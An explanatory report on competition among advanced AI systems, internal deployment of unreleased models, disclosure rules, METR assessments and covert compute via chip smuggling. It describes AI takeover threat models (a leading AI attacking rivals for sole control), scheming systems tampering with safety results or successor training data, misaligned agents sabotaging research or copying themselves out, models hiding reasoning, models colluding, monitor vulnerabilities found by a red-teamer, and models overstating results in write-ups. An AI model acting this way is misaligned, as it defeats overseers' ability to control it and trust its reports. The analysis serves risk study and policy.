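If two future systems were seven weeks apart, like the OpenAI and Anthropic models compared in the first section, and a defence took three weeks, the leader would succeed with any attack it could prepare in under ten weeks. If the lag were one week, it would have to prepare the attack in under four.

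This formula omits the speed of improvement because the model assumes that both AIs take equally long to become powerful and that any attack completed in time succeeds. In reality, the same lead gives a larger advantage when improvement is faster. If capability doubles every six months, a system that is three months ahead is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If it doubles every week, the system is about 8,000 times as capable. Training a new model can take months, which suggests slower doubling, but an AI might also improve its own tools and methods without retraining.

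Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives an example of the same effect, in which an AI takes nine months to get from human level to the point where it drives most of its own progress, and then only three more months to become superintelligent. A project with a six-month lead would reach superintelligence three months before its rival's AI began to drive most of its own progress.

The outcome also depends on whether attack is easier than defence. If a rival's software has 100 security flaws, and attacker and defender each have time to find only one at random, there is a 99 percent chance that they find different ones, so the attack nearly always works. If the defender has the resources to find and repair all 100, the attack always fails. Heavy spending on security can therefore shift the advantage from the attacker to the defender. Defenders also have to install their repairs in time, which is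 already difficult, as the Firefox finding in the first section shows.

A leading AI system that could attack its rivals might still decide not to. Suppose it values sole control at 100, peaceful coexistence at 40 and the result of a failed attack at 20. Attacking is then worthwhile if the chance of success is above 25 percent. If its rivals could retaliate so severely that failure was worth −100, the chance would have to be above 70 percent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect a leader to attack in most cases unless failure carries a substantial penalty.

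Having more rivals makes an attack less attractive. An AI with an independent 80 percent chance of disabling each of four rivals has only a 41 percent chance of disabling them all. The rivals could also combine against it, even if none could resist it alone. In the model, an AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead is more likely to spend its time on defence, since its attack may come too late and another AI may already be preparing to attack.

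*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, a student dissertation (Wu, 2022), gives two more reasons why a leader might not stay unrivalled. The leader cannot disable a project it does not know about, and its rivals need less time to build a system that can resist it than one that can dominate it. Secrecy may therefore protect a balance of power, but it can also lead to wars that better-informed rivals would have avoided, as in the gas field example in the previous section. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model leaves out bargaining, so it includes the benefit of secrecy but not this risk.

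Anything that prevents a misaligned leader from eliminating its rivals also prevents an aligned leader from eliminating misaligned rivals. Encouraging more projects shortens the lags between them, but as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out, it also makes it harder to agree not to build such systems at all, or to find and disable dangerous ones.

### One system compared with five

If the only powerful system has a probability p of failing, the chance of catastrophe is p. With five systems, that chance depends on how many failures the world can survive.

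Under an any-failure rule, a single bad system is enough to cause a catastrophe, and the formula from the second section applies. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) conjectures a version of this rule, in which even one AGI with an incentive to seize power could make the whole system unstable, because the others might be drawn into an arms race or a war.

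Under a majority rule, three sound systems can contain the other two. A catastrophe then requires at least three failures, which has a probability of

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

if the systems fail independently. The table also shows what happens when half of each system's risk comes from a flaw that all five share.

| Chance that each system fails | One system | Five, any failure is fatal: independent | Five, any failure is fatal: half shared | Five, three sound ones suffice: independent | Five, three sound ones suffice: half shared |
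|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 14% | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 49% | 6% | 11% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% | 88% | 50% | 40% |
| 90% | 90% | 99.999% | 99.9% | 99% | 94% |

In the first row, five independent systems are about 40 times as safe as one under the majority rule, but a shared flaw removes most of that safety. The majority rule stops helping once each system has more than a 50 percent chance of failing. If each has a 90 percent chance, which matches Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's thought experiment, five systems are more dangerous than one unless a minority of sound systems can protect people.

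Measurements of ordinary mistakes suggest that failures would be far from independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven model families to judge how 1,000 pairs of sentences were related. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs. If they had made their mistakes independently, this would probably not have happened even once. The average correlation between two models' errors, φ, was 0.39. Kohli estimates how many independent votes a panel of n models is worth with the formula

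n / (1 + (n − 1)φ)

Together, the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and panels of five averaged just under 2. For comparison, the half-shared case in the first row of the table has a correlation of about 0.49. A correlation of 0.39 would give a risk of about 2 percent under the majority rule if it came from a single shared flaw.

Correlations between pairs of systems do not show how often all the systems fail at once, so estimates based on them may be optimistic. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems. Every model was wrong on 17 of them (5.2 percent), about 2.5 times as many as the pairwise correlations predicted, though an estimate based on 17 problems is rough. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so shared mistakes may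 not disappear as models improve. However, a wrong answer on a test is very different from an attempt to seize power, and nobody has measured the correlation for failures of that kind.

### Which rule fits the real world

Whether rival systems would hold each other in check probably depends on the kind of harm. If a misaligned system released a deadly pathogen, four aligned systems could help develop a vaccine but not undo the release, so the any-failure rule would be roughly right. If it tried to take over the economy by buying companies, the others would have months to notice and respond, so the majority rule would fit better.

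Five AI systems that each have an independent 5 percent chance of failing are safer than one such system if the others can contain at least about four-fifths of failures. The threshold is almost the same when half of the risk is shared. To find out whether real systems would meet it, researchers would need to know how quickly a single system could do irreversible damage and how quickly the others could stop it. Security exercises could measure part of this by having one AI attack and several others defend, with equal resources.

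Detection is easier to test. Researchers could hide a deliberately misaligned model among sound ones from other developers, then record how long the others took to expose it and how many sound models they wrongly accused. They could also offer models a reward for reporting a misbehaving model from a rival company. If the models still protected it, the majority rule would look much less plausible.

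To measure shared failures, developers would have to run the same safety tests and publish the result for every question. Average scores are not enough, since two models that each fail 5 percent of a test might fail the same questions or completely different ones.

The systems' shares of power also matter, but the majority rule counts every system equally. If one misaligned system ran on 60 percent of the world's AI chips, four aligned ones might not be able to contain it.

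## Models that companies use before outsiders see them

A company can use a new model internally long before selling it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) call this internal deployment in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report for Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They predict that companies will use a growing number of their most advanced systems only in-house, possibly for as long as the systems are in service. A well-known company could then take the lead in AI without outsiders noticing.

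### How a known company could become a hidden leader

The process starts when a company gives a new model to its own researchers, which it can do with fewer restrictions than customers would get. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that companies often use "helpful-only" versions in-house, which comply with any request. They may also let an internal system read private code, launch training runs and direct other AI systems. The model then writes code and runs experiments that would otherwise wait for a person. AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable workers an AI company has, so Stix and colleagues expect the company with the best model to gain the most from automating their work. The faster research produces a better model, which replaces the first, and the process repeats while outsiders see only what the company decides to release.

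An example with invented numbers shows how misleading the public ranking could become. Companies A and B each take six months to build their first model. B continues at that pace and releases each model as soon as it is ready. A uses each new model for research, which makes its work 1.5 times as fast as before, and waits six months before releasing it. A finishes its first four models after 6, 10, 12.7 and 14.4 months, while B finishes its first two after 6 and 12. After 15 months, A has built four models but released only the first, while B has released two, so outsiders think B is ahead.

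A's acceleration assumes that research doesn't get harder. If each model also took 1.5 times as much work as the last, the two effects would cancel out and A would need six months for every model. A chip shortage could have a similar effect, because an agent that designs an experiment in a minute still has to wait for it to run. The example also gives B no help from AI, but the leading companies all use their own models in research. One of them could build up a hidden lead only if its internal models were better than its rivals' or stayed private for longer.

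Faults can pass from one model to the next. Acharya and Delaney warn that the effects of a single security failure could spread through later generations of models. Stix and colleagues are especially worried about "scheming" systems, which covertly pursue misaligned goals. A company might unknowingly use one to automate its research, or even to replace its safety researchers. The system could then tamper with safety results or with the data used to train its successor.

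### How much of the research AI already does

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's model research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leading" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*). Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the estimate depends partly on how accurate their ratings are.

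If Claude did its 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would take 74 percent of the time it used to, making it about 1.35 times as fast. The actual gain could be smaller, because Claude's work takes time and people have to check it, or larger, because Claude also helps with the tasks that people lead.

In mid-August, according to OpenAI figures reported by Fortune (2026), the company's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. This ratio does not show how useful the agents' work was, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, from November, gives a better idea. In October, agents completed without help an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The success rate was 79 percent for monitoring training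 runs and 25 percent for writing the code that serves models.

The success rate depends partly on which tasks researchers chose to give the agents. If researchers keep the hardest work for themselves, the agents look better than they are. If they assign harder tasks as the models improve, the rate understates the improvement. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reported that OpenAI's researchers were assigning longer and more complex tasks, but agents still did little high-level planning.

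In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, from October 2026, Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. The models' write-ups overstated these results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the human method.

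Both companies' figures can be right even if current models are poor inventors. Agents can speed up research by writing code and monitoring experiments while people supply the ideas. Research would still depend on people, and progress might stall if it needed new ideas more than extra experiments. Epoch AI's test also covered only one invention, and a company's best internal model might have done better.

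The most direct evidence on speed comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Its staff worked at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026 and compared the company's recent progress with its progress from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's main estimate, that the models' scores on an index of benchmarks have since risen 1.9 times as fast (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low.

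According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which AI does best.

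Models are also becoming too capable for existing tests to measure well. In May, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview could succeed at least half the time on software tasks that take an expert about 17 hours. Bello (2026) points out in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI* that METR called its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure, even in public models.

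### How long models stay in-house

Companies rarely announce when their staff start using a model, so outsiders have to work out the delays from later statements. The mathematics model that OpenAI held back in August 2025 is an early example. In 2026, Anthropic said that its staff had widely used Claude Mythos Preview during the later stages of its development, before it told the public about the model on 7 April. On average, staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity from using it, according to Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*

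Companies have since published some of their internal models' work. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical manuscripts that an internal model had produced. In November, an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. The proof was made with an unreleased research version of Claude. That month, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, based on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. These people may know the models well, but they gave no scores that would allow a comparison.

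The examples show that companies sometimes use a model for months before releasing it, but not how long the usual delay is, because a company that wants to conceal its progress can stay silent. *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as working towards self-improving AI while warning of its dangers, and calls the October report a rare look at this work.

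Even a short delay in releasing a model can hide which company is ahead. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were only about seven weeks of progress apart on Epoch AI's index, so if the company with the lower score kept its best model private for three months longer than the other, it could be the leader.

### Reasons to release a model and reasons to wait

The strongest reason to release a model quickly is money. A model that only employees use brings in no sales, but the company still has to pay for its chips. With competitors so close, a company that held back a finished model for six months could also lose many customers.

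A chip answering customers' questions cannot run research agents at the same time, and rivals can learn from a released model by studying what it does. Stix and colleagues therefore expect companies to cut back on releases as internal use becomes more valuable. Companies can still earn some income, for example by selling an older model and keeping the best one. Some people who spoke to Mills want the strongest models to stay inside the companies, with outsiders getting some access through products for business, science and other fields.

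While several companies have similarly capable models, competition probably limits most delays in releasing them to months. Competition would put less pressure on a company so far ahead that even its second-best model outsold everyone else's. Such a company would be the most dangerous one to have a secret model, and it would also lose the least by keeping the model secret.

Companies also hold models back because the models are unsafe. Employees told Mills that researchers had not found a way to control the most advanced models, and that some of these models hid their reasoning or gave a misleading account of it. Some employees doubted that their companies could ever release these models safely, and there was debate about whether to keep future models for internal use or not train them at all. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson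 said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down even if doing so hurt its own interests.

In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* explained why a model can do harm before its release. Thieves can steal the weights, employees can misuse the model, and a misaligned agent can sabotage research or copy itself to outside computers. A safety test just before release comes too late to prevent any of this. In-house precautions may also be weaker. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning said that companies had often not put internal safeguards in place. If a company stopped releasing its models but kept using them, these dangers would remain, and customers and independent researchers could no longer find and report faults in them.

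### Which laws reach internal models

Several laws cover internal models to some extent. Kwon and Casper compared the main ones in January 2026, along with a bill in the US Congress:

| Law or bill | Does it cover internal models? | What the company has to provide | A weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, signed September 2025 | Yes, explicitly | Confidential risk summaries every quarter, and incident reports within 15 days | Leaves key terms such as "extensively" undefined |
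| New York's RAISE Act, signed December 2025 | Yes, explicitly | Similar summaries, and incident reports within 72 hours | Does not protect whistleblowers |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Probably, if a company puts a system into service for its own use | A general safety framework, and reports of serious incidents | Requires a detailed model report only when the model goes on the market |
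| US Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced September 2025 | Not in practice, because enforcement starts with external release | Code, data and weights, if the regulator asks | The regulator has to know already which companies to ask |

The EU Act exempts AI systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. A company might argue that the exemption covers a model that only helps to design other models. The argument would be weaker if the same model also wrote code for the company's products. Kwon and Casper consider the exemption narrow, but nobody had tested its limits.

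Kwon and Casper identify two further problems, one of which is timing. A released model usually has a fixed version that an evaluator can test, but a company can keep changing an internal one. The EU code requires developers to reassess the riskiest models after a "material" change, but developers decide which changes count. Quarterly reports may also be too slow. In the example of companies A and B, A finishes its second, third and fourth models within four and a half months.

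Regulators also depend on what companies tell them. When a released model misbehaves, users complain and journalists write about it. An internal model attracts no such attention, so a regulator may not know that it exists. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act includes an independent check on the companies' summaries. By contrast, the US nuclear regulator has inspectors on site who can see monitoring data as it comes in. SB 53 does protect certain employees who report problems, and they may be the most likely to expose a false summary.

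Governments have sometimes narrowed their own view. In 2025, the United States revoked an order that made developers report models trained with more than a set amount of compute. As Bello notes, a draft of China's 2023 rules on generative AI covered unreleased systems, but the final version exempted them. (The next section covers projects that governments run themselves.)

### What METR was allowed to see

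Outside evaluators can check some of what companies report, if the companies give them access. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have taken part in pilot risk assessments with METR and given it free access to models. METR (2025) planned to combine assessments of individual companies into regular public reports on the whole industry. Assessing companies instead of one model at a time helps because a company's riskiest model may be one it has not announced.

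At Anthropic, METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff. Over eleven weeks, they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on computing power, staffing and the performance of unreleased models. They did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or to the unreleased models themselves.

Anthropic also had the right to remove non-public information from the published results. It removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. That is a reasonable concern in a race, but the removals leave readers unable to check how METR reached its conclusions. However, METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether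 METR's findings depended on that material.

Anthropic's public and private accounts differed on how much AI had sped up its research. In the risk report it published in August, Anthropic wrote that the speedup was considerable but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version. Its central estimate was just under two, and although Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private data that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement may have been accurate, but readers could not tell from it how close the company was to a twofold speedup.

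METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The review came out on 5 November, sixteen weeks after the date it assessed. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same kind of risk, partly because it relied on a survey whose sample size and wording made it weak evidence.

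Anthropic deserves some credit for giving critics this much access. But METR's work depends on the consent of the companies it assesses, and a company with more to hide could allow less access. In October, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over evaluators' publications because they worried about trade secrets.

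### Proposals for disclosure

In April 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed questions that companies should answer about the capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance of the models they use internally. For example, a company would state how its internal models score on tests of AI research, whether they work unsupervised for minutes or days, and what share of the changes to its training process a human expert reviews. It would also say whether it had tried to make its models fool their monitors, and roughly how many employees could use the models.

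The proposal covers any model that does important work inside the company, even if customers can use it too. This is sensible because a public model with permission to change the company's training code can do damage that a customer's copy cannot. Companies would report test scores after each major update or every 90 days, whichever came first.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that some of the answers could make a race worse. If a company revealed that it had moved many of its chips from serving customers to internal research, competitors might move theirs too. They suggest publishing only general summaries and giving the details to regulators or trusted evaluators in confidence. As an example of how outside scrutiny can improve safety, they cite David Rein of METR, who spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new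 vulnerabilities.

Stix and colleagues suggested a way to persuade companies to cooperate. Before using a highly advanced system internally, a company would describe the system's abilities and safeguards to selected government agencies. In exchange, the government could help with energy supplies and security. The deal would appeal most to a company that was short of electricity or afraid of theft, but it might not persuade one that wanted to hide its lead from the government.

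Countries without leading AI companies have less to offer. In October 2026, Bello called on Canada and the EU to jointly demand visibility into internal models at their Montreal summit. Bello argues that agreed danger thresholds are of little use if outsiders can't see the models most likely to cross them, or if companies can move the thresholds. In April, Anthropic acknowledged that a new model met the literal wording of its original threshold for chemical and biological weapons, though not the level of risk the company had in mind. Anthropic rewrote the threshold in May. Leaders from 29 countries and the European Commission have backed a Finnish-Norwegian proposal for an institution that could convene governments when models reach certain capabilities.

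Canada and the EU could threaten to keep a company out of their markets, but that would matter little for a model the company never intended to sell. They would have to let the company sell its other products only if it reported on its internal models.

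## How far a hidden project could get

A government that wanted to build advanced AI in secret would need chips, electricity, staff and algorithms, just as a company would. It could also try to steal a finished model. Chips would probably limit it most, because they have to come from factories that somebody may be watching.

The limit is tighter for some countries than for others. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The US government could therefore supply a secret programme by arrangement with just one of them. China would find this harder, because the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to it since October 2022. Most evidence on how chips move in secret comes from attempts to get around those restrictions.

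### Chips smuggled to China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought AI chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI compute and 3 percent of the world's, or roughly what xAI owned at the time.

Epoch AI reached this figure by studying both the diversion of chips from the legal supply chain and the sales in China that usually follow.

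The first calculation starts with diverted or missing chips. Indictments and news reports from 2024 and 2025 describe about 282,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) of them, nearly 90 percent from two cases. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of equipment, which Epoch AI counts as about 141,000 H100e. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 equal about 111,000 H100e.

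The documented total of 282,000 may include false allegations and chips that never reached China. But investigators also miss some smuggling. Epoch AI's central guess is that they detect about a quarter of it, which alone would raise the total to 1.1 million. A detection rate of 80 percent would raise it to only about 350,000. After also discounting the doubtful cases, Epoch AI gets a median of 530,000.

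The second calculation starts in China, where selling the chips is legal and reporters can talk to dealers. Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumes between 38 and 150 dealers, most selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It then adds an allowance for buyers who do not use dealers, and gets a median of 700,000 chips. The final estimate is a weighted average of the two calculations.

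An earlier estimate by the newsletter ChinaTalk of 452,000 H100e by the end of 2025 falls well within Epoch AI's range. Their agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent estimates would be, because both drew on the same 2024 study by a Washington think tank.

Newer data suggest a larger total. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 4 December 2026) reported that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. An H100 uses about 700 watts, or roughly 1,400 with cooling and other equipment. If the 1.5 gigawatts include that equipment, they would power about 1.1 million H100s. The total in H100 equivalents would be higher if many of the chips are newer and more efficient. Chips that arrived in 2026 may explain some of the difference from Epoch AI's median.

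Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, a report for the research organisation C4ADS, traced three routes into China:

- Universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Sellers without the usual credentials bundled the chips into much larger contracts. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry.
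- Traders sent 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025.
- Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, and the people who ultimately own it may have ties to China.

The first two routes together carried less than 1 percent of the value in the Supermicro case. Kondi counted only chips that public documents mention by name, so the real traffic is almost certainly larger. Trade statistics also suggest gaps in the records. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

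Some compute never appears in smuggling estimates because the chips stay abroad. In June 2026, the think tank FDD described an enforcement gap that let overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies buy an unknown number of restricted chips. China also makes its own chips, sometimes with parts obtained by deception. According to IFP's *The H20 Problem*, Huawei used shell companies to buy more than two million advanced chip dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. It also stockpiled a year's supply of fast memory before US controls took effect, because the plans for them had leaked nearly six months earlier.

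### Why smuggling is not evidence of a secret programme

This evidence shows that hundreds of thousands of chips can cross borders without the US government stopping them, but not that anyone has gathered them for a secret AI project. Many of the buyers seem to be ordinary businesses. For example, one broker described in Epoch AI's sources arranged a $120 million order for a company that makes electrical appliances.

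Links between data centres and the armed forces are also weak evidence of a hidden project. Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) identified 856 organisations involved in building China's AI data centres and found that at least 88 had ties to the military, the defence industry or organisations under US sanctions. But outside analysts could identify these data centres, and an army that can use them has less need for a secret one.

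A secret programme would also take chips away from a country's own companies. If 660,000 H100e was a third of China's compute, the whole country had about two million at the end of 2025, and a project with 500,000 would have used a quarter of them. Losing that many chips may hurt those companies more now. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writes that Chinese developers depended on smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and the outputs of American models, and that in November 2026 the US government and AI companies moved to block all three. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as a result. A government would then have to decide whether a secret project was worth slowing its companies further.

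### Electricity, buildings and staff

At 1,400 watts each, 500,000 H100s would need about 700 megawatts, roughly two-thirds of the output of a large nuclear reactor. Newer chips could do the same work with perhaps 400 megawatts. China generates more than a thousand times as much, so finding the electricity would be easy, though hiding its use would be harder (the next section covers detection). A government could spread the chips over several smaller sites, but chips training one model have to exchange data constantly, and distance slows them down.

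*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of what a secure US government project would require, calls for a new data centre with security built in from the start and warns that the essential infrastructure takes years to obtain. The study is mainly about keeping Chinese spies out of an American project, but a government that wanted to hide a project would face similar delays. It would have to begin long before it needed the system, possibly before it knew whether rivals were doing the same.

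A secret programme would need fewer people than chips, but some of those people would be hard to find. China was able to recruit such specialists and have them work in secret on its own machines for printing the most advanced chips. A comment on the AI Futures Project's scenario, discussed below, cites a December 2025 Reuters report that former engineers of ASML, the Dutch company that makes these machines, had completed a prototype in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. But journalists found out about the project, and after about six years of effort the prototype had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for that was 2028.

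A single employee can also take knowledge out of a company. The Cipher Brief describes how Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, secretly copied company files. Within weeks of the first theft, a Beijing company offered Ding a job as chief technology officer. Ding later founded an AI company in China, and told Google about neither the offer nor the new company. Google noticed unauthorised uploads only in December 2023.

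A hidden project could replace some of its missing staff with AI agents, as the leading companies have begun to do. But agents run on chips, so this would worsen the project's chip shortage.

### What a stolen model would save

A secret programme could start by downloading an existing model. In December 2026 it could have used Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was only about three months behind the best public models on Raschka's measure. Stealing a model would be worthwhile mainly if a developer had a much better one internally.

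*The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) argues that US companies are inviting such a theft. In July, the security company Hacktron broke into OpenAI by taking over two employee accounts. Harjas concludes that a government's hackers could easily steal the company's secrets, and that the theft of an AI that can do AI research would wipe out the American lead just when companies needed that lead so they could slow down for safety. Access to employee accounts does not prove that Hacktron could have copied a model's weights, which are very large files that companies may guard separately. But a government could spend years on the attempt and recruit someone inside the company.

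If training the stolen model took 10^28 operations, a project with 500,000 H100e running at 40 percent of their theoretical speed would have needed about 19 months to train it. The theft would save that time but would not give the thief more chips. If the original developer had 30 times as many chips, it could run 30 times as many copies of the model and use them to build the next one. The thief's model would be as good as the developer's for a while, but the thief would then fall behind unless it could steal again.

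### How much compute could disappear under an agreement

Secret compute matters more if everyone else has agreed to limits. In *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) imagine that the United States and China make such an agreement in 2029 (a later section covers its terms). Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, also estimated how many chips China could hide.

Its supplement on covert projects estimates that China could obtain 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute (an 80 percent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This assumes that China runs the diversion well and starts a year before the agreement, and that the US government enforces the rules competently. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay by Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, explains why the share is so small. Most AI chips are in enormous data centres that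 use as much electricity as a power station produces, and sales records from companies such as Nvidia would lead inspectors to most of the others. Alexander estimates that 98.5 percent of the chips could be traced.

The scenario assumes that the world will have about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, so the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e. The AI Futures Project has used two figures within this range. The supplement's median estimate of what a good effort could divert was 1.5 million, before allowing for the chance that monitors would find the project. The story of a Chinese covert project that accompanies the main scenario uses about 500,000, which does not contradict the median because it is an assumption about one particular project.

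At 40 percent of their theoretical speed, 500,000 H100s would perform 2 × 10^20 operations a second, or about 1.7 × 10^27 in 100 days. That would be enough to train GPT-5 about 26 times, if Epoch AI's speculative estimate for that model is right. The same calculation for the rest of the range gives:

| Hidden compute (H100e) | Share of 200 million | Operations in 100 days | Multiple of GPT-5's training |
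|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.1% | 6.9 × 10^26 | 10 |
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 1.7 × 10^27 | 26 |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 5.2 × 10^27 | 79 |
| 2.8 million | 1.4% | 9.7 × 10^27 | 147 |

The absolute amount of computing power a project has determines which models it can build. If a model trained with 10^27 operations could help design a pathogen, it could do so no matter how many chips other countries had. A project with 500,000 H100e could repeat GPT-5's training in less than four days.

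A hidden project's share of the world's chips matters for staying ahead, because developers use compute to test ideas and run research agents as well as to train models. A project with 0.25 percent of the chips can do much less of this than its rivals. Its share also depends on whether others keep their chips. In a discussion of the scenario, the AI Futures Project said that a hidden project with 100,000 chips would gain little if other countries still had theirs, but might gain a real advantage if those countries had destroyed their chips and chip factories. Those 100,000 chips could repeat GPT-5's training in about 19 days.

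Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips, 3 percent of the world's compute, provides a rough check on the AI Futures Project's range. It is more than twice the top of that range, but smugglers had several years, and documented cases alone account for more than 40 percent of the median, which means that much of the smuggling left evidence. The comparison suggests that the one-year limit is important, because a government that expected an agreement three years in advance could start hiding chips much earlier.

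### How long the hidden project would take

In a comment on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a member of the AI Futures Project estimated that a covert project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the agreement, and about a 10 percent chance of reaching the level of top human experts undetected before 2040. The commenter put the chance that the agreement would collapse or seriously weaken by then at about 50 percent, so on these figures an open return to racing is more likely than a successful covert project.

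These odds look surprisingly low, because without the agreement the scenario's leading companies would have reached superintelligence about a year later, in 2030. A reader asked why a hidden project that could read all the published research would need more than ten years to finish one year of work. The team replied that progress depends on compute, and the hidden project would have very little of it.

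The accuracy of this answer depends on how strongly compute drives progress. If research speed were proportional to compute, a project with a thirtieth of the chips would need 30 years to do one year's work. If it rose only with the square root of compute, the project would need about five and a half years. The team's answer of more than a decade lies between these cases, but nobody has measured the relationship for research that AI systems do mostly by themselves. The AI Futures Project says that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it is still very uncertain.

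Another reader pointed out that AI chips may last only about five years in constant use. A project that took ten years would have to replace them secretly while inspectors watched every chip factory. This makes a slow project less likely to succeed, but wouldn't affect one that finished within five years.

### Whether better algorithms could replace missing chips

The main objection to these estimates is that a hidden project might find, or read about, a much more efficient way to train AI. Critics of the scenario think researchers will probably discover an algorithm that produces superhuman AI on modest hardware. The researcher Steven Byrnes expects that once this happens, tens of thousands of groups worldwide will be able to train a superintelligence from scratch.

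One reason to take a hidden project seriously is how little computing power the human brain may need. By one rough estimate, the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, about as many as a single H100, although such estimates vary enormously. If that estimate is right, 500,000 H100e has the computing power of about 500,000 brains, and today's methods waste most of it.

The AI Futures Project replied that sudden improvements in design that work with little compute have been rare. Researchers have long been able to think about brain-like designs, and their lack of success suggests that the problem is hard. A reader who agreed estimated that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. Such methods may show their value only in large experiments, which a hidden project could not run. Other advances, such as huge collections of training tasks or software designed for a particular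 chip, are hard to copy. An idea that fits on a page of notes would be much easier for the hidden project to obtain.

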